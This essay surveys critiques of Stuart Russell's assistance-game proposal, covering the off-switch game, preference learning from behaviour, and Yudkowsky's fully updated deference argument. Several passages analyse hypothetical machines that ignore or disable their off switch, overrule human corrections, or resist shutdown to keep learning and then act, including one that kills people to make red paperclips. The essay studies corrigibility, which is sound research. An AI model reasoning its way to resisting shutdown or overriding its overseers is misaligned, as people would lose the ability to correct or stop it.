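# Reception and criticism of the assistance-game proposal in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

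## Russell's proposal and the first reviews of the book

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the best-selling AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He warns that if researchers build superintelligent machines along present lines, humanity may lose control of them. His technical remedy is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out unsure what those preferences are. Russell calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI, meaning AI with a mathematical guarantee, under stated assumptions, that people will be happy with the result.

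Reviewers in the general press mostly discussed Russell's warning about AI. His proposed remedy was examined most closely by alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and later by philosophers. They disagree with Russell about how a machine could infer preferences from fallible people, whether a machine that keeps learning would continue to let people switch it off, and how much the existing proofs cover.

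### The standard model and the three principles

Russell criticises the definition of machine intelligence that most AI researchers have used since the field began, which counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so their designers supply one (a goal to reach, a loss to minimise or a reward to maximise), and the machine searches for the best way to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model and points out that control theory, economics and statistics use it too.

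The scheme works only if the objective is complete and correct, as it is in chess. Russell argues that nobody can write such an objective for a machine operating outside the laboratory, and that the better the machine is at its job, the more damage the omissions do. He credits the point to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician, who made it in 1960 after seeing a checkers program learn to outplay its author. One of Russell's own examples is a climate-control system told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, which does so by reducing the human population to zero. He thinks a milder case has already happened. Recommendation algorithms on social media, built to maximise clicks, shifted users' tastes so that their clicks became easier to predict. People may not be able to switch such a machine off, because almost any fixed objective gives a capable machine a reason to prevent it.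 Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so once it has been switched off.

Russell replaces the standard model with three principles, which he intends as guidance for designers rather than as code. First, the machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, the machine does not initially know what those preferences are. Third, its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behaviour. Preferences cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. Behaviour includes choices, as well as the inaction, commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures that Russell (2022) lists in *If We Succeed*.

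The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, is the unusual one, but this uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more about the objective. Russell grants that a machine that can never learn more may as well average over the possibilities and maximise the average, which returns it to the standard model. He argues that this averaging is a mistake whenever more evidence can still arrive while the machine is running, because waiting or asking can then lead to a better result.

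Russell and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, gave the principles a mathematical form in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now known as the assistance game. In this game, a human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows the payoff at the start. The machine begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of human preferences, and revises it as the human acts. As Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explains in his summary of the book, the shared payoff can reward the human drinking coffee without rewarding the robot drinking it, so the robot need not seek coffee for itself.

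In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that Russell pioneered in 1998, a machine infers a person's goals by watching them act as if unobserved. In an assistance game, the human knows that the machine is learning and may choose actions that teach it something. The machine has to decide when it has learned enough to act.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models whether such a machine would let people switch it off as a single decision. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, but the machine has only a probability distribution over U. The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the action and accepting the human's decision to allow it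 or switch the machine off.

| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would stop it | Payoff if the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through in full. A machine assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. It treats every value of the booking to her between -40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range, while doing nothing is worth 0. If these were the only options, the machine would book.

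If it can ask first, Alice will say yes when the booking has positive value to her and no when it does not. Six tenths of the range lies above zero, so the chance of a yes is 60 per cent, and the average value of the bookings she approves is 30. When she refuses, the value is 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40 per cent chance of a harmful booking, with an average value to her of −20.

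The general result needs one assumption about the human, namely that she allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Given that, deferring is never worse than the best of the machine's other moves. It is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof is short. With a rational human in charge, deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0, in every possible case. A machine that decides alone has to pick one course for all cases together, so it gets the larger of U's average and 0. In symbols, with E for the average over the machine's beliefs:

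E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The machine has an incentive to ask even when it is quite confident. Neth moves the range to run from -10 to 90, so that the machine is 90 per cent sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the machine's belief follows a bell curve. The advantage of deferring shrinks towards zero as the machine's uncertainty falls.

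They compare the result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value to someone who will use it well. Alice's answer gives the machine information about the sign of U. An off switch that tripped at random would give it no such information, so the machine would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

Russell bases a broad claim on this model. In the book's first chapter, he writes that uncertainty about objectives implies that machines "will necessarily defer to humans", and he calls the uncertainty a feature, not a bug. The theorem is narrower. It covers a single decision put to a person who makes no mistakes about her own interests, and it assumes the machine knows that she makes none.

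### What the first reviewers judged

The publisher printed endorsements from two eminent AI researchers and the writer Brian Christian. Judea Pearl, whose work on probabilistic networks changed how AI systems handle uncertainty, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called it essential reading on machines that do what people ask but not what they intend. Pearl and Bengio were writing about the danger, while Christian praised the remedy, crediting Russell with showing a way forward more clearly than any other researcher. Publishers print only praise, so these endorsements are not assessments, though Pearl's is of some interest because he said he had changed his mind.

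Kirkus Reviews endorsed the case in *Human Compatible* for planning ahead for machines that can outsmart people. Gilbey (2019) welcomed the book as a bold attempt to assess where AI is heading. James McConnachie was less enthusiastic in *The Times*, finding the technical parts too difficult for a popular book and the philosophical parts too easy.

Two critics rejected Russell's account of the danger. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* in October 2019. He was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. He also did not consider one of the book's imagined machines, which asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, to be intelligent.

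The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point at the end of that month in a *New York Times* article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She argued that human intelligence is an integrated whole, and that emotions, desires, social judgment and even biases that look like defects may be part of what makes it general. She concluded that a machine with general intelligence would also have to acquire common sense and values, which would temper how it pursued its objectives. She thought such machines were many decades away, if not centuries, and acknowledged that she could not prove her central claim.

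This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "intelligent". By Russell's definition, the ocean machine is intelligent because it achieves its objective, while Leslie and Mitchell use the word to include judgment about which objectives make sense. The disagreement is also partly about fact, and Mitchell's argument on that point has a gap. A generally capable machine plausibly must understand human values, if only to predict what people will do, but her case depends on the further claim that it must also be motivated by them. Russell's climate machine could know that people object to extinction, but its objective gives that knowledge no weight.

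Mitchell says almost nothing about Russell's remedy and never mentions the three principles. She objects to the idea that designers could "insert" objectives into a general intelligence, but Russell also thinks that nobody can insert the right one, and his proposal starts from that premise. A reader who knew the book only from her essay would think he defends the approach he wants to abandon.

In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, Dihal (2020) found the book's explanations of AI among the clearest available and its writing surprisingly funny. But she thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about algorithmic injustice or the energy that computing consumes, and she rated catastrophic warming or a world war as a much greater risk to the next generation. Her objection concerns how much attention the danger deserves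 and doesn't address whether Russell is right about it. Her only remark on his remedy, that he holds a "confusing utilitarian view", rests on a mistake. She quotes his definition of a *beneficial* machine, one whose actions should achieve our objectives, as if it were his definition of intelligence, although the book's main purpose is to distinguish the two.

Scott Alexander's long *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, was unusual in discussing both halves of the book at length. He valued the book first as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. The earlier landmark, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), was by a philosopher and full of outlandish scenarios, whereas Russell had made the same subject sound normal. Alexander had reservations about how Russell did this. He thought the chapter on present-day misuse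 relied on popular alarms about deepfakes and online radicalisation that the evidence did not support, and he cited studies finding that YouTube's recommendations do not naturally radicalise viewers. If those alarms came to look silly, people might later discount the serious warning. The criticism applies to one of Russell's main examples of a wrong objective at work, but his argument about fixed objectives does not depend on that example.

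Alexander illustrated Russell's remedy with a stock example, a machine ordered to make paperclips. Under the standard model, a powerful enough machine turns forests into paperclip mines and fights anyone who tries to stop it. Russell's machine treats the order as evidence of what its owner wants. If it thinks the order most likely means "bend this metal rod" but gives a small probability to "convert the whole world", it asks. If it starts turning the owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunges for the off switch, it treats the lunge as further evidence of what the owner wants and does not resist. The same reasoning applies to feedback. A standard system rewarded whenever its owner says "thank you" might do best by extorting the words at gunpoint. Russell's machine treats the words only as evidence that it has done a good job, which a forced "thank you" does not provide.

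These are off-switch games told as stories, and they keep the assumption that the machine can trust the human's interventions. Alexander told Slate Star Codex readers that there was "a lot of controversial math" behind the proposal and that he had skipped all of it. He noted that choosing a prior is difficult, and referred technical readers to a critical article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to discussions in the *Alignment Newsletter*.

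In *Russell's Human Compatible*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to two things Russell had ruled out. The first was running copies of human brains on computers as a route to advanced AI, which Russell dismisses as so obviously a bad idea that he will not discuss it. Hanson, who had written a book on such copies, replied that they would be human minds in robot bodies, so any argument against them based on control would apply equally to ordinary people. The second was machines loyal only to their owner. Russell worries about how such machines would treat third parties. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, for example, a machine that serves only her might arrange for Ivan to be even later.

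Rohin Shah published his summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He was then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group that Russell founded, so he was hardly a hostile reader. He accepted the move from the standard model to machines that pursue our objectives, but doubted that it was enough. He thought large-scale learning might produce powerful systems without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell expected, and that such a system could end up pursuing something other than the objective its designers trained it on. The third principle also requires a model relating people's preferences to their behaviour, which Shah thought would be extremely hard to get completely right. Since an uncertain machine lets people shut it down, they might be able to correct the model's mistakes as they came up, but he was not sure this would be enough.

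## Objections to learning human preferences from behaviour

Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the machine's ultimate source of evidence about human preferences. But a machine can learn preferences from behaviour only if it has a human model, an assumption about how what people do depends on what they want. In one of Russell's examples, a robot called Robbie sees Harriet accept a window seat on a flight without opening the seat map, and concludes that she has no strong wish for an aisle seat. That follows only if she noticed which seat she had and was not in a hurry. If she was rushing, Robbie can infer almost nothing from her choice.

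Most systems that learn from people assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). Here U is her utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much she wants it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

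This model allows for mistakes, but real mistakes are often systematic. For instance, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge very small probabilities. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but lights up out of habit on ten evenings in a row. A machine that assumes she does what she prefers 80 per cent of the time will multiply the odds that she prefers smoking by four after each cigarette. After ten, it will have wrongly raised those odds about a millionfold.

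Rohin Shah points out that many alternatives never occur to people. He was writing his newsletter as one step in a larger plan, without considering whether to become a fireman, so the fact that he was writing it was poor evidence that he preferred writing to fighting fires. People may also want one thing during an experience and another when they remember it, and it isn't obvious which preference a machine should serve.

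A machine can remain unsure what a person wants even if she never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can infer from an action that is optimal under two different goals. For example, someone who wants bread might have to fetch flour first, while someone who wants cake could equally well start with flour or eggs. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing her fetch flour would raise the probability of bread only to two thirds.

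An assistance game offers a way round this problem, because the human knows that the machine is learning. In Russell's paperclip game, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while Robbie watches. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Her values for one paperclip and one staple always add up to a dollar. If she values a paperclip at 45 cents, she would make two staples when working alone. With Robbie watching, she does better to make one of each. He then infers that she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and makes 50 of each, which are worth $50 to her. But if she forgets about Robbie and makes two staples, he infers that she values a paperclip at less than 44.6 cents and makes 90 staples, worth $49.50 to her. She loses only 50 cents, entirely because Robbie wrongly assumed that she was choosing with him in mind.

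Russell acknowledges that his theorems assume a rational human. He compares this to an engineer assuming a perfectly rigid beam, but says his own assumption is probably much worse because people are not even close to rational. He says the theorems' insights still hold when human behaviour is somewhat random, but that it is far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

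A machine might try to learn people's errors and their preferences together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that it cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores actions and situations by how much she wants them, and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. They assume the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, which is the best data it could have.

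Take a woman who orders tea whenever a café offers tea and coffee. At least three descriptions fit her perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tea more than coffee | Takes what she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee more than tea | Takes what she wants least | Tea |
| Neither more than the other | Orders tea regardless | Tea |

A machine that believed the middle description would bring her coffee, and watching her for another year would not correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner always maps the reward function to the behaviour, even if that planner ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour regardless. It follows that whatever a machine does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function compatible with everything it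 has seen.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine cannot rule out perverse hypotheses, such as a woman who always takes what she wants least, just by preferring simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so wanting tea and choosing well is about as simple as wanting coffee and choosing badly. Some absurd descriptions are simpler still, such as a person who wants, at every moment, exactly what she is doing. A realistic account must specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that these details make the realistic account longer than the absurd ones.

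Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that preferences cannot be learned from behaviour if simplicity is the only assumption, but it leaves open learning them with further assumptions about people. They say it is no reason for despair. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A designer could build some of these into the machine. This would qualify Russell's third principle, because part of the machine's estimate of preferences would then come from its designer and could not be checked against behaviour.

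Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. It explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and it gives more weight to decisions people make after long deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and judged it extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that it confuses human goals with evolution's goals. That objection applies to theories that explain biases by the environment in which people evolved, but it has less force against a model that only accounts for the time and effort thinking takes.

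### A prior that leaves out the truth

A machine can also fail because its prior excludes what the person wants. This error and a wrong human model, which makes the machine misread its evidence, are both forms of misspecification. In Russell's simplest case, the robot Robbie is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, but her true value is 12 cents. Robbie eventually becomes certain that it is 25 cents, the closest value its prior allows.

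In a harder case, which Scott Alexander retells in his Slate Star Codex review, a person values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the machine expects a single number, it has ruled out the truth without anyone intending it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities, explains why evidence never repairs this:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

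If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence, so the machine's confidence has to go to other hypotheses. Suppose the machine considers only "12 cents every day" and "80 cents every day", and assumes that each day's behaviour indicates the true value nine times out of ten. In a typical week, the five weekdays point to 12 cents and the two weekend days to 80. That multiplies the odds in favour of "12 cents every day" by 9³, or 729. After four such weeks the odds are about 280 billion to one, so the machine is almost certain of a value that is wrong every weekend.

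Giving the true pattern even a very small prior probability would have prevented this. Each week's evidence is 81 times more probable under the true pattern than under "12 cents every day". If the machine had started by considering the true pattern a millionth as probable as "12 cents every day", then after four weeks it would have favoured the true pattern by 43 to one.

Alexander explains that admitting every possibility also fails. The machine could then learn only that this person values paperclips at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January, when standing in her bedroom. If the prior treats how much she values paperclips at each moment as an unrelated fact, every hypothesis about tomorrow predicts today's behaviour equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities for tomorrow unchanged.

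To generalise from behaviour, a machine must assume some regularity, such as that one weekend will resemble another. A prior can encode this assumption by giving simple patterns more probability than complicated ones, without ruling the complicated ones out. This preference for simplicity helps the machine find patterns in behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it does not help identify which of those patterns are mistakes.

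### Faulty beliefs and the off switch

Ryan Carey applied the worry about misspecification to the off switch two years before Russell's book appeared. The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs are right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) concluded that if a programmer has made a mistake, the machine may not be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

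In his main example, a human recommends actions and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the machine computes 2 + 52θ. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the machine learns about θ can change its choice.

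The error coincides with the harmful value of θ in 5 per cent of cases. These cases lower the human's expected value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that ignoring it has a higher expected value.

Carey then tried to fix the switch. If the designers hard-code the machine to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and press the switch if the machine does something else. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a route that avoids the switch, the faulty machine takes it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the switch reduces the machine's reward. Any small benefit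 from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, brings the problem back.

A test of the machine's own accuracy may not catch the error either. Carey considers an earlier proposal in which a machine obeys for a trial period, checks how well it predicts the human's orders, and defers permanently if it predicts badly. This check would fail if the software treated two different actions, one better and one worse, as the same action and always performed the worse one. The machine would record the human choosing that single action every time and rate its predictions as perfectly accurate. After the trial it would perform the worse action indefinitely, and would therefore ignore the off switch if the better action was shutting down.

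Carey chose his numbers so that the failures would outweigh everything else, and they are not evidence of how likely such errors are. His conclusion rests on the purpose of an off switch. It is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, so it should still work when the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions contains a critical error. He recommended a small shutdown module with rigorously verified code, which the rest of the machine has no incentive to remove. He thought designers could describe such a machine within the CIRL framework, so his criticism is compatible with using assistance games.

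Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found that the guarantee can also fail when the machine's beliefs are correct. The off-switch game lasts one round, so the machine loses no future opportunities by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave extended the game to 100 rounds, with two possible actions. The machine proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that the action is harmful, but the other action may still be valuable and 99 rounds remain. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round, and then proposes the other action.

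Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" can fix this problem, but other realistic changes caused trouble again. People misjudge long plans, and a machine that knows this may overrule them. Breaking plans into small steps makes them easier to judge, but the machine then needs approval for every step, even picking up a mug. If answering questions takes up the human's time, the best machine will sometimes act without asking.

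These failures are milder than Carey's. The machine usually pauses or gathers more information and is unlikely to carry out the action the human rejected. Shah had described a similar case in 2019, in which a machine disabled its off switch and then did nothing until it understood its owner. He called this "hardly a catastrophic outcome" and thought the serious danger was a machine that becomes confident of the wrong preferences. Gleave's example is a machine confident that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the machine may dismiss her correction as a human error, because its model of humans allows it to conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

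### Russell's reply and the reviewers' doubts

Russell advises against giving the machine a prior that excludes the truth, and says it should always assign some probability, however small, to any logically possible preferences. He recognises that this becomes harder once the machine must consider more than the price of paperclips. In his example, Robbie helps to manage the climate and has a list of things Harriet might care about, such as sea level, rainfall and hurricanes. The colour of the sky is not on the list, so Robbie turns the sky orange to slightly improve something that is.

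Russell's solution is for the machine's prior to leave room for an unlimited number of unknown features of the world. If a person's decisions make no sense in terms of the features already in its model, the machine should infer that something else matters to that person and try to find out what. Russell says he knows of no working examples, but considers the idea consistent with current thinking in machine learning. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

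In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell also suggests that machines might get a good prior from reading books and novels, which show people making choices and sometimes explain why. This would help with preferences that nobody thinks to state, such as a preference for a blue sky. But Russell notes that readers sometimes have to work out a character's motives, and a machine would need a model of humans to do the same.

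Shah thought the growing set of hypotheses could work in principle but raised two practical doubts. The computation may not be feasible (Carey had likewise called reasoning over all possible worlds and values "quite intractable"), and people's preferences change over time. A machine could accommodate a change of mind by attaching dates to preferences, but the more freely it does this, the less it can infer about next year's preferences from last year's behaviour. Shah reported that Russell wanted more research on both problems.

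The reply has another gap. The machine adds hypotheses only when its current ones explain the evidence badly, and the worst errors in a human model may explain it perfectly. The hypothesis that someone loves coffee but always takes what she wants least fits every order of tea, and Carey's confused machine predicts every command. Shah noticed part of this when he discussed what critics call fully updated deference, the worry that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn. He said that a wrong human model could cause this, as could a wrong prior. He was less worried about the prior. He thought Carey's criticism was serious if designers could not write even a reasonable prior, but he considered it a strong claim that they could not.

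Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had spent two summers at CHAI, admired the book but had a more general objection. He was bothered that Russell's design needs many components to be right enough at the same time, including the model of human error and the machine's account of what people believe. Still, he thought it silly to dismiss a research programme just by listing its unsolved problems, since the research is meant to solve them.

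The machine must also identify the person whose preferences count, and Turner thought this might have no clean solution. A machine that learns about the world builds its own representation of it, and designers cannot specify "this person" in a representation that does not yet exist. If they fix part of the representation in advance, the machine may have reason to alter that part to make better predictions. A slight error in identifying the person could lead the machine to serve the supposed preferences of something that is not quite that person.

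For contrast, Turner imagined a machine that estimates how a man called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest rating. His intuition, which he did not prove, was that errors in these estimates would produce poor choices but almost never a machine working against human interests. The machine does not have to reconstruct everything Hugh wants from his behaviour, but it still has to identify Hugh and predict his considered judgement. It also depends on Hugh being able to judge the actions it proposes.

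### Preferences as the wrong target

The objections so far accept that a machine should satisfy people's preferences but question whether it could learn them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject Russell's first principle, that satisfying those preferences should be the machine's goal. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those values sometimes do not determine which option to prefer. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number and so must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

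They also argue that preferences depend too much on time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. These standards would give a machine something to follow when its user's wishes conflict or give no guidance, but it would still have to infer what its user is trying to do.

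Russell assumes that people have "roughly coherent and more-or-less stable preferences about the future", and concedes that this is one of the assumptions without which "we might as well go home". He describes the changeability of preferences as a serious philosophical challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deny that everything depends on preferences being coherent and stable, since a machine could follow the standards of its role even if its user's preferences were neither.

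Russell acknowledges that conflicts between people are a problem when a machine cannot satisfy everyone. He sees no difficulty in people merely wanting different things, because a machine can learn to predict each person's preferences without adopting any of them. He doubts that laws could restrain machines that serve only their owners, because he expects such machines to find loopholes. Shah was less pessimistic, suggesting that if everyone had a powerful machine, people might keep punishing antisocial behaviour much as they do now.

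Russell leans towards giving everyone's preferences equal weight, following the economist John Harsanyi, but acknowledges that philosophers and economists have argued for more than 150 years about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Harsanyi's supporting theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Russell notes that when beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards people whose predictions come true. He says that work on adapting ideas from psychology, economics, political theory and moral philosophy to these problems "has barely started". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that many AI systems follow different standards that people have agreed on, which would avoid adding up preferences. But people with the same conflicting interests would still have to negotiate those standards.

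## The 2022 exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell about switching the machine off

A machine that defers because it is unsure what people want has a reason to defer only while people can still teach it something. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised this problem, known as fully updated deference, and many alignment researchers give it as their main reason for doubting Russell's proposal. Scott Alexander tried to explain it to a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), where he also published Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether today's training methods could produce such a machine, but when they argued about the off switch, they assumed for the sake of argument that one existed.

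### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky had written down the argument by 2017. He starts with a machine that has several candidate utility functions and a rule for using evidence to choose among them. In an assistance game, the prior and the human model together make up this rule. The designers hope that when people reach for the switch, the machine will conclude that they know something about its goal that it does not, and that stopping will let them serve that goal better. For this to work, the machine must believe that what people do depends on which utility function is correct.

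But if it believes that, it can find out which utility function is correct by watching people. If it expects to pursue the goal much more effectively than they can, its best plan is to stay on, learn, and then act. If any uncertainty remains after it has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, it will maximise the average over the utility functions that are still possible, which, as Russell grants, returns it to the standard model. A capable machine can predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown before it has finished learning.

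None of this has to harm people if the learning rule leads the machine to what they value. Yudkowsky is concerned with the case where the rule leads it to something else. People would then want to stop the machine or rewrite the rule, and the machine would have the same reason to prevent them as one built with the wrong goal from the start.

Yudkowsky considered making the machine believe that it can never learn the answer from human behaviour. This would also remove its reason to defer, because it would no longer expect people to serve the correct goal well if left to themselves. He concluded that designers would need a machine that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after accounting for people's attempts to stop it. It is hard to see why a machine that knew this would not correct its reasoning. Yudkowsky likened the difficulty to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts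 perfectly, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. He thought the puzzle might suggest a way forward, but he had no solution.

### Alexander's paperclips and staples

Alexander's machine assigns equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The machine takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves the other two theories equally likely. Suppose fully achieving the correct goal is worth 1, making the wrong product is worth 0, and people left to themselves would achieve a fraction h of what the machine could.

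| What the machine does | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes red paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes yellow staples | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | h | h | h |
| Resists, learns more, then acts | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

Without the last row, the machine accepts shutdown whenever h is above 0.5. More uncertainty lowers this threshold. With a hundred equally likely goals that have nothing in common, a guess is worth only 0.01, so the machine accepts shutdown if people would achieve more than a hundredth of what it could. This is the argument for expecting an uncertain machine to defer.

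Yudkowsky added the last row. If resisting shutdown and learning first loses 5 per cent of the value through delay, that plan is worth 0.95, and shutdown is better only if h is above 0.95. Adding more theories makes guessing worse, but it makes learning first worse only if the learning becomes slower or less reliable. If a machine were far more capable than people, it would expect h to be low, so it would resist.

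The machine's resistance to being switched off would benefit people if one of the three theories were correct, but none is correct in the story Alexander uses to explain the danger. The machine has learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it does not yet know. People try to shut it down, arguing that a future they built themselves would at least contain plenty of that colour. The machine asks which colour it is. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Alexander admitted that he had chosen an outrageous goal, but said that the machine would resist in the same way if its goal were only 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent wrong.

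Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this in their 2016 paper on the off-switch game. In their model, the human at the switch is the machine's only source of information about the objective, and they call this an important limitation. If there were other sources, they write, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference depends on where the machine can get information, as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

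In the hotel example, asking Alice was worth 18. If the machine could learn from her old emails, without losing any value, whether the booking would benefit her, it could expect 18 without asking. It would then have no preference between asking her and reading the emails, and even a small chance of her answering wrongly would make it prefer the emails.

Russell later co-wrote *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which proves a more general result. If a machine knows everything the human knows, or if she can tell it everything she knows, the two can do as well as possible without the machine ever deferring to her. The human loses nothing by this, because the proof assumes that she and the machine have the same payoff.

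### Russell's replies

Russell thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the proposal. Russell's machine starts with a weak prior, spread over many possible utility functions, and narrows it down gradually. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. He said it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to every human preference except filling the universe with paperclips in one of three colours. In that case, the example would only show again that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off, which Russell has always accepted.

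Yudkowsky answered that the machine does not have to be certain. It stops learning when further information is no longer worth obtaining, and its average over the remaining possibilities may then be far from what people value. He believes this would happen with any learning rule anyone yet knows how to write, and that a machine maximising such an average would destroy everything people care about.

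Russell's reply addresses a prior that leaves out the truth, but not a model of humans that leads the machine to misinterpret the evidence. However, Yudkowsky's answer is a prediction about every rule people might write, and he did not prove it.

Russell also asked what would be wrong with a machine that kept observing. In the off-switch game, "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other. He saw no problem with this action if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, perhaps because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine cannot be sure that people will allow it, so it asks for permission.

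This is a good answer if the worry is about the period of observation itself. Yudkowsky is more worried about what the machine does afterwards. Having refused to shut down, it can still act, and by then it may think it knows what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine defers only if it believes the human will make the right decision. If it thinks the human might stop a good action by mistake, it prefers to act without them.

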